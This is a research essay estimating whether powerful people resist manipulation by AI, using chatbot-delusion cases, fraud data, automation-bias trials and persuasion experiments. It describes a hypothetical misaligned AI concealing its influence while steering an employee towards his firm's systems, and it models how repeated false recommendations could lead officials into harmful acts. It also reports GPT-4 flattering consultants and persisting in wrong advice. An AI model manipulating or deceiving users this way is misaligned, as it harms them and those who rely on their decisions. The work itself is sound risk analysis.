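Four of these five people worked in computing, perhaps because people in that field took up chatbots early and use them heavily. A commenter on one of the forum posts discussed earlier thought that engineers seemed surprisingly resistant to emotional attachment to chatbots. These cases show that technical knowledge is not a reliable defence, though the commenter may still be right about engineers in general.

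Probably none of the five would meet the one-in-100,000 threshold for leverage used in the ChatGPT example. A software architect at a financial firm may come closest, depending on which systems he could change and who reviewed the changes.

A more powerful person, a managing partner at the multibillion-dollar venture capital firm Bedrock, attracted attention in July 2025 for his social media posts, which Wilkins (2025) reported on in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to*. He had invested heavily in AI companies, including OpenAI, and claimed to have used ChatGPT to uncover a "non-government agency" that had harmed more than 7,000 people and "extinguished" 12. A software engineer publicly urged the investor's friends and family to check on him. The investor did not respond to Wilkins's request for comment, and he should not be counted as a case, because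 social media posts are no basis for a diagnosis.

The investor's posts could put his claims in front of many influential people at once, but within about a week some of those people were voicing concern about him. At least in this case, having a large audience also exposed his claims to many possible sceptics.

### Which cases come to light

Hospitals and journalists both see a skewed sample of cases, and for social position the skews probably run in opposite directions.

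The Vanderbilt data include only patients ill enough to be diagnosed with psychosis. Severe illness makes it harder to study and hold a job, so a clinic's patients probably have less money and authority than people who have had such delusions do on average. An executive who believed for three weeks that she had solved physics, but kept working and recovered without being diagnosed, would not appear in the records.

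Reporters and support groups hear from people who can tell their story, which is easier for those who have recovered, kept their chat logs and speak the right language. Moore and colleagues, for example, excluded eight logs because they weren't in English. Editors may also prefer a story about a successful man who was ruined to one about someone who was already on disability benefits and relapsed for the fifth time.

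Journalists also write about people who aren't professionals. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 review, summarizes work by Chung and colleagues on 36 media-reported cases of psychiatric deterioration. The severe outcomes fell disproportionately on adolescents, who have almost no leverage.

A simple formula shows how much this selection could matter. Let d be the chance that a case involving someone with leverage enters a collection, divided by the chance for an average case. Then:

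apparent R = R × d

If the true R is 0.1 but a powerful person's case is ten times as likely as anyone else's to reach a newspaper, R will look like 1 in newspaper reports. Hospital records could err in the other direction, making a true R of 1 look like 0.1 if a hospital is one-tenth as likely to record a powerful person's case. Nobody has measured d for any of these sources, so a count of prominent people in either kind of collection would reveal little about R.

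For the most powerful people, d may be low everywhere. The head of a listed company who has a breakdown can pay for a private psychiatrist and, with a share price to protect, has good reason to avoid reporters. Such cases could be missing from both hospital studies and news archives.

HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* is more reassuring than *Manipulating Minds*, the study it covers. The study found that cases are "not concentrated" among people with leverage, but the article claims that the most likely near-term risks are "unlikely to affect individuals in critical roles". The article's claim is stronger, because at R = 1 some officials would still be affected over time.

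### How long they keep their positions

Leverage can disappear during an illness, because delusions tend to make people lose their jobs, their savings and the trust of those who would have to carry out their instructions. So even if R were 1 when delusions begin, it could be much lower by the time anybody is ready to do something drastic.

The cases suggest that this often takes months. Daniel was still working when he began talking to his glasses for hours a day, and his spiral lasted half a year. The software developer had been using her chatbot for about a year before she saw a psychiatrist, and her work had suffered by then. But these accounts are clearer about when the chatbot use began than about when the delusions did. Asia Business Daily leaves out the most important detail for this question, whether the neurologist was still seeing patients when he decided that his bag contained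 a bomb.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a delusion lasts six months and that, every three months, half of those still in their jobs lose them. Averaged over the six months, about 54% of the people who had leverage at the start would still have it, which would cut the overlap at any given moment by a little less than half. To cut it tenfold, half of those remaining would have to lose their jobs about every 13 days.

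The protection is stronger if people take drastic action late, when the belief is firmest. On average, about 32% would still be in their jobs during the last two of the six months. This reduction is useful but small compared with the uncertainty in R.

These people's actions during their illness are more reassuring than how long they kept their jobs, because the actions did not draw on any professional authority or access. Daniel drove into the desert, the neurologist abandoned his own backpack, and the developer suspected her husband. The BBC also found a man in Northern Ireland who went outside at 3 a.m. with a knife and a hammer after a character in the Grok chatbot told him someone was coming to harm him. He believes he would have used the hammer if anyone had been there. These actions endangered the people themselves, their families or passers-by.

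That may be because nothing was steering these people towards their work. A sycophantic chatbot elaborates on whatever the user brings up, such as loneliness, religion or a troubled marriage. A misaligned system trying to get something from a financial firm would have reason to ask a man like Daniel about the firm's software, and to keep him rested, employed and plausible to his colleagues. Loss of position protects against this only when the delusion shows, and these accidental cases provide little evidence about a system trying to hide it.

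The protection also depends on the kind of leverage. Other people can usually take away authority and access, so an employee who starts talking about aliens may lose both within hours. The owner of a company may have no one above them who can do that. Expertise can survive dismissal, at least once the worst of the illness has passed. People can also usually spend their own savings without anyone else's approval.

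## Are wealthy and educated people harder to defraud?

Researchers know much more about who falls for fraud than about who develops delusions while using a chatbot. Fraud is probably the best-measured case of people being talked into acting against their own interests, and some surveys record victims' income and education. The results depend on the type of fraud. Victims of investment fraud tend to be richer and better educated than average, while victims of lottery fraud tend to be poorer and less educated. In everyday consumer fraud, income seems to make little difference.

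### Investment fraud and lottery fraud

The clearest comparison comes from the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006). NASD was a self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, and the research team included staff from AARP, an organization for older Americans. The team interviewed 150 randomly selected non-victims over 45 and 165 people who had each lost at least $1,000 to fraud. The reported percentages imply that 71 of the victims had put money into fake investments and 94 had fallen for lottery scams, in which a caller typically announces a prize and asks for a fee to release it.

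| | Non-victims | Investment-fraud victims | Lottery-fraud victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| College degree or more | 37% | 69% | 24% |
| Income under $30,000 | 44% | 26% | 62% |
| Living alone | 41% | 28% | 57% |
| Financial questions answered correctly | 41% | 58% | 32% |

The investment victims answered 4.6 of eight finance questions correctly on average, against 3.3 for the non-victims, although the researchers had expected the victims to know less. The 73 non-victims who looked like active investors averaged 3.9, and the gap between them and the victims narrowly missed statistical significance. But only 34% of the investment victims knew that diversifying reduces the risk of losing money, and knowing this would probably have helped them most.

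One explanation the researchers suggest is the "expert snare", in which a swindler praises the victim's expertise and the victim avoids asking basic questions for fear of looking ignorant. They favour the simpler explanation that knowing how bonds work doesn't help anyone recognize a sales tactic.

The researchers also analyzed 128 transcripts of calls from con artists to undercover investigators posing as elderly victims. The callers averaged nearly nine persuasion tactics per call. Lottery callers talked mostly about the prize. Investment callers held long, repeated conversations about the target's personal life, which let them adapt the pitch. One con artist told the researchers that he spent the first 15 minutes of each call praying with a religious victim. Lottery and investment victims may therefore differ partly because they responded to different pitches.

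These results give rough values of R if we use a college degree as a crude proxy for leverage and assume the non-victims are typical of the population. R is about 1.8 for investment fraud (69% divided by 37%) and about 0.6 for lottery fraud, so the direction of the effect depends on the type of fraud.

I would not lean on the exact values, because the victims came from lists that were not random samples.

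The comparison group may also be unusual, since 78% of the non-victims the team contacted refused to be interviewed, compared with 50% of the investment victims. This difference suggests that the victims were more willing to talk to a stranger who phoned them.

The investment victims were better off than average, but many had been through hardship. Some 23% had recently lost a job, against 9% of non-victims, and 52% had suffered a serious illness or injury, against 36%. This fits the idea that some susceptibility is temporary and can affect successful people. The researchers do not settle whether the link is causal, and some of the other hardships they list, such as foreclosure, could have come after the fraud.

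### Everyday consumer fraud

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has run surveys with much better samples. *Mass-Market Consumer Fraud in the United States* (Anderson 2019) reports on telephone interviews with 3,717 adults. In the previous year, 15.9% of them had been victims of at least one of the frauds covered, which included bogus computer repairs, false demands for money owed to the government, and goods that never arrived.

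Income made no clear difference. The rate was 15.5% among people with incomes under $24,000, peaked at 19.7% between $36,000 and $59,999, and was 15.4% at $180,000 or more. Differences this large would appear by chance more than half the time if income had no effect. Education mattered slightly. The rate was 13.5% among college graduates, 16.1% among people who stopped after high school, and 18.9% among those with some college or technical school. If a degree again stands in for leverage, R is about 0.85.

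Financial pressure was a much better predictor. Among people with more debt than they could handle, 30.5% had been victims, about twice the rate of everyone else. Among those who expected their income to be much higher in three years, 25.2% had been victims. After Anderson controlled for age, education and other characteristics, their rate was still 13 percentage points higher than that of people who expected no change. Expecting a much higher income probably doesn't keep people away from power, though debt probably does.

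However, these were mostly small frauds, with a median loss of $100, and the survey excluded investment fraud. Paying for shoes that never arrive, for example, is weak evidence of how someone would handle their life savings.

Victims also don't always admit they were defrauded. When the NASD Investor Education Foundation team questioned people whose losses it had already verified, only 20% to 60% admitted to being victims, depending on the question's wording. Anderson's survey reduces this problem by asking about specific experiences, but if rich victims are more embarrassed than poor ones and so report less, the similar reported rates across incomes could still hide a real difference.

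General statements about "fraud victims" can therefore mislead. The FINRA Foundation's *Exposed to Scams* (2025) lists financial literacy among the traits that earlier studies had linked to victimization. But in the 2006 study, investment fraud victims had above-average financial literacy and lottery fraud victims had below-average literacy, so pooling the two groups would hide both patterns.

### Why victims differ from other investors

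People need money before they can lose it in a fake investment, so victims will look richer than the general public even if wealth has no effect on judgment. Comparing victims with other investors is a fairer test.

DeLiema, Shadel and colleagues (2020), in *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud*, conducted a telephone survey of 214 victims and 813 general investors found by random dialling. They note that earlier studies had found that victims had higher socioeconomic status than the US population, but had seldom compared them with other investors.

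AARP published results from what appears to be the same survey. Of the victims, 58% received at least one investment sales call a month, compared with 32% of general investors. And 42% of victims made five or more investment decisions a year, compared with 11%. Much of the difference may therefore lie in how many chances each group had to make a mistake. (Con artists also call known victims again, so some of the extra calls may have come after the fraud.)

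Victims were also more likely to agree that the most profitable returns are often found in investments the government doesn't regulate (about 48%, against 30% of general investors). Someone who believes that will probably respond differently to the same call.

### Targeting, yielding and loss

These studies mix together things that a risk estimate has to keep apart. For one person over one year:

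expected loss = t × y × L

Here t is the chance that a fraudster seriously tries to defraud a person, y is the chance that the person gives in, and L is the amount they then lose. A survey that counts victims measures t × y, and a total of reported losses reflects all three. Only y resembles susceptibility. L is a form of leverage, and t depends on the fraudster's choices.

Suppose that fraudsters prefer rich targets, and that rich people are harder to fool but lose more when fooled. The figures below are invented.

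| | 1,000 modest savers | 1,000 wealthy investors |
|---|---|---|
| Share targeted (t) | 10% | 60% |
| Share of targets who give in (y) | 10% | 4% |
| Average loss (L) | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Victims | 10 | 24 |
| Total loss | $50,000 | $4.8 million |

The wealthy investors are 2.5 times harder to fool, but they are 2.4 times as likely to become victims, and as a group they lose 96 times as much. A researcher who looked only at the number of victims would wrongly conclude that wealth makes people gullible.

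The evidence is strongest for L. When scammers pose as a bank or another trusted organization, victims' losses are often limited only by the money they have available (FTC, 2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints about internet crime, recorded $20.9 billion in losses in 2025. The average loss per complaint was about $5,000 for people in their twenties and about $38,000 for those aged 60 and over.

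Age is an imperfect stand-in for wealth, since older people may also be lonelier or in worse health. But the figures do show that a group can be defrauded less often and lose more each time. In sextortion, where a criminal threatens to publish sexual images, people in their twenties filed 22,061 complaints and lost about $330 each, while people aged 60 and over filed 6,121 and lost about $2,400 each. In Anderson's survey, people aged 75 and over also had the lowest victimization rate of any age group, at 7.9%.

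The size of the loss depends even more on the type of fraud than on age. Phishing and spoofing, in which criminals pose as a trusted sender, made up 19% of the FBI complaints but only 1% of the losses. Investment fraud made up 7% of the complaints but 41% of the losses, an average of about $118,500 per complaint. According to HousingWire, people aged 60 and over lost $3.52 billion to investment fraud, $1.04 billion to fake technical support and $584 million to romance scams.

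The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) attributes the long-term rise in reported fraud losses largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Reported losses reached $15.9 billion in 2025, up from over $12 billion in 2024, and investment scams accounted for about half of the 2025 total. These figures cover only people who complained, and the FTC cites research in which just 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

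AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026) splits the FTC's figures by age, with $4.3 billion lost by people aged 50 and over and $2.3 billion by younger adults. Together these are less than half of the total, presumably because many reports give no age. The FBI sorts its complaints by age, state and type of crime, but not by income or education, so the newest data can't update the comparisons from 2006 and 2017.

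Access to an employer's money is closer to leverage than personal wealth is. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive and gets an employee to send the company's money. The average loss in the FBI's data was about $123,000 per complaint, slightly more than for investment fraud. How much the criminal can steal depends on what the employee can authorize, and the employee may earn a modest salary. Such access can also increase the damage from an ordinary scam, as when the president of a Kansas bank embezzled from it to pay scammers.

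There is much less evidence for y. Kieffer and Mottola (2016) estimate from a 2012 survey that 10% of Americans aged 40 and over have been victims of investment fraud. In the same survey, the FINRA Foundation found that over 80% of respondents had received an offer to join a potentially fraudulent scheme. If both figures cover the same kinds of offer, roughly one in eight people who received such offers accepted at least one. The chance of accepting any single offer must be lower, because most people probably received several.

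Neither figure is broken down by income, so the assumption that wealthy people are harder to fool is plausible but largely untested. A FINRA Foundation study gives it some indirect support. It found that people who had not heard of a scam were more likely to respond or lose money, and well-connected people presumably hear about more scams. But that would offer little protection against a form of manipulation that nobody had heard of.

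### Madoff's clients

Bernard Madoff's fraud shows how wealth and connections might also raise y. Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, until his arrest in December 2008. His clients' statements showed a total of about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. His victims included Yeshiva University and the charitable foundation of the writer Elie Wiesel.

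Madoff rarely needed to approach strangers. People heard about him at country clubs, or from fund managers who earned fees by placing money with him. He served on Yeshiva University's board of trustees alongside Ezra Merkin, a financier whose fund invested some of the university's money with Madoff. Prospective clients could see that people they respected had already invested and were apparently earning steady returns. Madoff's clients sincerely endorsed him, so he didn't have to fake endorsements as telephone con artists do.

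Their connections also made it harder to get an independent opinion. A client who asked a friend for advice might well be asking another client, much as the treasurer in the earlier example asks a colleague who relies on the same AI assistant. Many clients relied on Madoff's record and on one another. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, instead tried to reproduce Madoff's returns himself, and in 2000 he began warning the US securities regulator that they could not be real.

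We can't estimate how often trust spreads this way from Madoff's fraud alone, especially since it became famous partly because its victims were rich. But it shows that people can have wealth, education and a circle of successful friends and still be defrauded.

### What carries over to AI

Fraudsters have to choose their targets because long conversations take labour. The FBI reports that criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many cryptocurrency investment scams with the forced labour of trafficked people. Using that labour to target people with savings is profitable. A chatbot already talks to everyone who opens it, at little cost per conversation. A manipulative one could therefore seriously try to defraud people with modest savings as easily as wealthy investors.

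In the invented example, t would then be 100% for both groups, and 100 savers and 40 investors would give in. Of the wealthy people, 4% are susceptible, compared with 7% of all 2,000 people, so R is about 0.57. Estimating R from the number of fraud victims would give about 1.4, because fraudsters had sought out the rich. The high proportion of graduates among investment-fraud victims is therefore poor evidence that graduates would be especially easy for a chatbot to influence.

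The wealthy investors would still account for most of the losses, at $8 million compared with $500,000 for the savers, because they are 2.5 times harder to persuade but have 40 times as much to lose.

If an AI system chose its targets, as a recruiter does, t would again rise with leverage. The system would also need less groundwork than the investment callers in the NASD recordings, because many users tell a chatbot about their lives without being asked.

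Fraud data are least informative about deference, because people don't file complaints about an adviser they still trust. Most of Madoff's clients would have had nothing to report until the week of his arrest.

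## Do professionals resist a persuasive AI better than other people?

Experiments can reveal misplaced trust that fraud records miss, because the experimenter knows which advice is wrong. Researchers have run such experiments on doctors, consultants and managers. Few participants would meet the one-in-100,000 threshold for leverage, but their training and responsibilities bring them closer to it than most chatbot users are. Experience seems to help them somewhat, but they are still far from immune.

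### Taking in a message and yielding to it

Able people are not always the hardest to persuade. The psychologist William McGuire pointed out in 1968 that a message can influence someone only if they take it in, by noticing and understanding it, and then yield to it. In its simplest form his model is a product:

P(influence) = P(reception) × P(yielding)

Ability tends to make people better at taking in an argument but less likely to yield to it. A person who can't follow an argument about interest rates won't be persuaded by it, while an economist will follow it but may also see the flaw.

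In the invented example below, people who understand a message have an 80% chance of yielding to it if their ability is low, 60% if it is medium and 30% if it is high. Only the difficulty of the message changes from case to case.

| Message | Low ability | Middling ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% × 80% = 72% | 95% × 60% = 57% | 100% × 30% = 30% |
| Fairly hard | 10% × 80% = 8% | 50% × 60% = 30% | 90% × 30% = 27% |
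| Very technical | 1% × 80% = 0.8% | 10% × 60% = 6% | 70% × 30% = 21% |

Fairly difficult messages have the most influence on people of moderate ability, and very technical ones on the most able people, because hardly anyone else can follow them.

Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested these ideas in a 1992 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier experiments. People with middling self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem, as McGuire's model predicts. More intelligent people were harder to influence, with no peak in the middle. That would fit the model if most messages were plain enough for nearly everyone to understand.

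Both findings mildly support the small-overlap argument, since people who reach powerful positions are probably more confident and more intelligent than average. Chatbots may strengthen the pattern for intelligence because they can reword an argument until the user understands it, which makes most messages plain.

An AI adviser's recommendation, such as "Category 4" or "buy the second brand", is usually easy to understand, so its influence depends almost entirely on whether the person yields to it. Yielding depends on the adviser's record as well as the person's ability, so able people can still be prone to deference.

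### Doctors given wrong advice

Studies of doctors provide some of the clearest evidence, because diagnoses can be right or wrong and researchers can plant errors. Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard breast-imaging category. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

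| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. They still did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but part of that lead may come from knowing more about mammograms and not from deferring less. A simple model separates the two. Let u be a reader's accuracy without any advice and d the chance that they defer to a wrong suggestion. Then:

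accuracy with wrong advice = u × (1 − d)

If the very experienced readers would have been right 82.3% of the time unaided, their d was about 45%. The inexperienced readers' d would be that low only if their unaided accuracy was 36%, which seems very low for radiologists. If their unaided accuracy was 60%, their d was 67%. On these assumptions, the most experienced readers deferred about two-thirds as often as the least experienced, which is a real difference but much smaller than the tenfold gap that R = 0.1 would require.

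The percentages themselves may not hold in a clinic, because doctors would probably lose trust in a product that was wrong 30% of the time once they learned how their patients fared.

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course covering how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

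About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Blinded reviewers gave the physicians with sound advice an average score of 84.9% for their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

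The averages for the group with flawed advice include three cases in which the advice was sound. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the other three, and all six cases were equally difficult, these physicians put the right diagnosis first about 62% of the time when the advice was flawed. So they usually resisted the errors, or never looked at them, but the errors still lowered their accuracy a lot despite the 20 hours of training.

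Neither experiment, as reported, includes a group that received no advice, which makes deference look worse than it was. A physician who was given flawed advice and ignored ChatGPT completely would still score below the comparison group if the sound advice was helping that group. The gap between the groups therefore includes both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more to AI when an answer is harder to check independently. Showing the reasons for a recommendation did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust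 a wrong recommendation more.

In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't replicate the Pakistani one, because both groups saw the errors, but it suggests that some deference comes from not knowing when to be suspicious. The traffic light averaged ratings from three models of different families, so it would give little warning if those models shared the error.

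Other trials found doctors less ready to follow a chatbot. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier experiment in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well by itself. These physicians must have missed or rejected much sound advice. That kind of resistance would also protect them from a manipulative system, but it would deprive them of help from an honest one. Rushing worried that officials who gave up this help would fall behind rivals who accepted it.

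*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians in real consultations were copying the chatbot. A classifier did little better than chance at telling from the notes which physicians had help from it. The paper considers this compelling evidence that physicians were not directly adopting the chatbot's assessments. The result is reassuring about everyday use, but it is weaker evidence about manipulation, because the notes wouldn't show that a doctor had copied an assessment she would have reached anyway.

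### Managers and consultants

Business decisions often have no right answer to score against, which makes deference harder to measure. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders avoided this problem by using share prices in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), a *Harvard Business Review* article. They showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict its share price a month later. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, notes that each participant first made a private forecast. Half then put questions to ChatGPT, while the others discussed Nvidia with their peers.

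The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to one another became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. So seniority did not stop ChatGPT from worsening the executives' judgment, even though nobody had told it to persuade them.

The article gives stronger support for consulting colleagues than for any general weakness in executives. It had no comparison group of ordinary employees, who might have done worse. Every forecast was also about one company, Nvidia. If Nvidia's share price had risen steeply over the forecast periods, the ChatGPT users' extra optimism might have turned out to be justified.

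Consultants are paid to question a recommendation before a client acts on it. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied Boston Consulting Group staff who used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and tracked 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output. Stackpole, in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026), counts 244 consultants, and the 72 may be the ones who pushed back.

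When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it. It first added statistics that supported its original conclusion. If a consultant persisted, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but didn't change the conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly "we" language. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and say that it happened even when the recommendations were wrong.

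Walsh's account doesn't give the share of consultants who accepted a wrong recommendation, or compare consultants with people from other backgrounds. Randazzo says users end up persuaded or worn down, but counting rhetorical tactics can't establish how often that happens. GPT-4 is also an old model, and later ones may respond to challenges differently.

The consultants were careful enough to check the model's answers, but they did it by questioning the model itself, and the study casts doubt on that kind of check. Rushing's imaginary politician made the same mistake when he asked his AI to argue against its own accusation. The researchers sensibly recommend checking facts outside the chat, where a more persuasive reply can't change the result.

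### Education, knowledge and experience with AI

The experiments on professionals are small, and most have no comparison with the public. Trials of political persuasion include thousands of ordinary people, so they can test whether educated or well-informed participants are harder to persuade, but almost none of those participants will have much leverage.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest of these trials. Some 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to move them towards a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers recorded participants' education, political knowledge and trust in AI, but they didn't compare the effect across levels of any of these in their main results, so those results don't show whether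 education protects people.

They did give some of the models this information, including a participant's education, knowledge and trust in AI, so that the models could adapt their arguments. On average this added only 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and no method of personalization added more than one point. Apparently the models didn't need a special approach for graduates. But even if the same argument works best on everyone, it could move graduates only half as far as other people.

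*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether the persuasive effect varied with trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, political interest or breadth of news reading. The researchers specified these tests in advance and had a sample of 1,523 people. None of the five factors clearly changed the effect after correction for multiple tests.

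A sample of that size could easily miss a moderate difference, though. Before the correction, a one-standard-deviation rise in political interest appeared to raise the odds of persuasion by 23% under one version of the model's instructions and lower them by 24% under another. These opposite results suggest noise and show that the study could measure such effects only roughly.

The most useful figures come from the experiments that Clark and Tadepalli described, now published by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The experts in these experiments were the persuaders, so the title doesn't mean that experts can't resist AI. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. Both the experts and the AI systems tried to persuade online survey participants.

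No debater had to defend their own opinions against an AI. Debaters might be good at this because they know the techniques, but they have also spent years learning to find the merits in whichever side they were given. Eight hours of coaching, during which 43 of the debaters could talk to the AI and see its instructions, did not significantly improve their persuasiveness. This result doesn't show whether such coaching would help someone resist persuasion.

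The survey participants provide some evidence about resistance. The researchers tested whether 14 participant characteristics changed the AI systems' lead over human persuaders. Only two, initial opinion and knowledge of the issue, made a significant difference after correction. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The main text doesn't name the other 12 characteristics, so education may or may not have been one of them.

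These figures also measure the gap between AI and human persuaders, not the AI's effect alone. If knowledgeable people are harder for everyone to persuade, the AI's effect on them could be smaller while the gap stayed the same. The drop from 7.0 to 5.4 therefore doesn't show how much protection knowledge provides. At most, it is weak evidence that knowledge protects people slightly more against an AI than against a person.

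That hint would fit how the AI systems seem to persuade. They made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasive impact very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who already knows the subject should catch more of the false claims.

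A busy professional might be partly protected by reading less. When the researchers forced the AI systems to write as briefly and slowly as the coached debaters, the systems made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than the debaters. A minister who reads one paragraph of a briefing would receive even fewer claims. In McGuire's terms, her reception is low, which protects her from persuasion by argument but not from deference.

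### Inside and outside one's own field

The evidence that expertise protects people comes almost entirely from tasks within their field. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about mammograms better than novices did. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but made no difference to those of specialists, who presumably relied on their own judgment. In the political experiments, the knowledge that mattered was about the issue under discussion.

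These studies compare different people on the same task, so they don't show whether protection carries over to other tasks. Researchers could test this by, for example, giving senior radiologists wrong advice about both mammograms and a commercial lease.

The radiologists would probably do worse on the lease, because people defer more when a claim is hard to check. An expert can quickly check a claim in her own field against what she already knows, but a career in radiology doesn't make it easier to check a clause about service charges. That career might teach a general habit of doubt. However, the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in something similar, and the planted errors still hurt their results.

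This matters because people with authority tend to make decisions outside their field. A surgeon who becomes head of a hospital signs contracts for software and buildings. A health minister may be a lawyer by training and still have to decide about vaccines and pensions. For most of their decisions, they have no more expertise than the Nvidia forecasters had in predicting share prices.

People whose leverage comes from expertise are better placed to resist manipulation, since the most harmful thing they could do usually lies within their field. A virologist already knows which experiments are dangerous. But her expertise only protects her from false claims about virology, and a manipulator could lie about something else. A systems administrator knows what will happen if he switches off a firewall, but he may have no special ability to tell whether the emergency that supposedly requires it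 is real, or whether the message about it came from his manager.

### From a wrong answer to a drastic act

The experiments measure how much professionals defer to an AI on bounded tasks, such as when a radiologist accepts the wrong category. This differs in several ways from being led into a drastic act, such as sabotaging a power station because a chatbot urged it.

The tasks required an answer. A radiologist had to choose a category for every mammogram, and accepting the AI's suggestion took less effort than questioning it. When an AI urges someone to do something drastic, the easier option is to do nothing.

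The participants also had no reason to think the advice conflicted with their duties. The physicians wanted the right diagnosis and believed ChatGPT was helping them find it. A request to leak a file or disobey an order would go against what the person is trying to do, and would probably make them look for a reason to refuse.

The stakes were also low. No patient's treatment depended on the written cases, and the only real money in the persuasion experiments was a £1 bonus. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI systems got participants to give 14.7 pence more of it to charity, on average, than professional canvassers did. Donating is an action rather than an opinion, but we can infer little from it about what someone would do with their career at risk. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate. The change in political opinions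 also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. This fading would hinder a manipulator whose plan takes a year, but not one who needs a signature the same day.

Many drastic acts require a series of decisions. Suppose that each of five steps requires the person to accept a new false claim, and that the person has a 45% chance of accepting each one, the estimate for the very experienced radiologists. If the decisions are independent, the chance of accepting all five is 0.45^5, or about 1.8%. With ten steps, it falls to about 0.03%.

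Assuming the steps are independent probably understates the risk, because someone who has accepted the first false claim may find the next one more believable. If accepting the first raises the chance of each later step to 90%, the chance of completing all five is about 30%. The people who developed delusions over months of chatbot use seem to have followed roughly this pattern.

For these reasons, the experiments are weak evidence about acts that look drastic to the person doing them. But a very harmful act can look routine. The intelligence report that almost led the US military to board a Chinese ship began with an analyst's query to a chatbot, and a treasurer who pays a supplier's invoice into the wrong account is doing an everyday task. People with leverage make many such decisions, which are bounded tasks much like those in the experiments.

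For a routine decision, repetition helps the manipulator. If a harmful approval takes only one decision, and an official would accept a false recommendation 10% of the time, the chance that she accepts at least one of ten is about 65%, assuming that the attempts are independent and that the ones she rejects don't make her suspicious. She might well stop trusting the system if she discovered that the first recommendation was false, but if she only disagreed with it, she would probably read the next one as usual.

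## Are officials and executives less open to influence than the public?

Hardly anyone in those experiments could order an air strike or write a budget. In other studies, political scientists have run the same experiment on ordinary citizens and on office-holders, who come closer to having that kind of leverage. The two groups usually respond alike, but these studies could easily have missed differences that would matter for the overlap.

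### The same experiment on both groups

*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) has the largest collection of such experiments. It covers 162 treatments that researchers had given both to members of the public and to political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. A treatment is whatever the experimenter varies, such as whether participants read a newspaper opinion piece before giving their views.

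The comparison uses a difference-in-differences design. A researcher measures how much the treatment changes each group's answers, then subtracts one change from the other:

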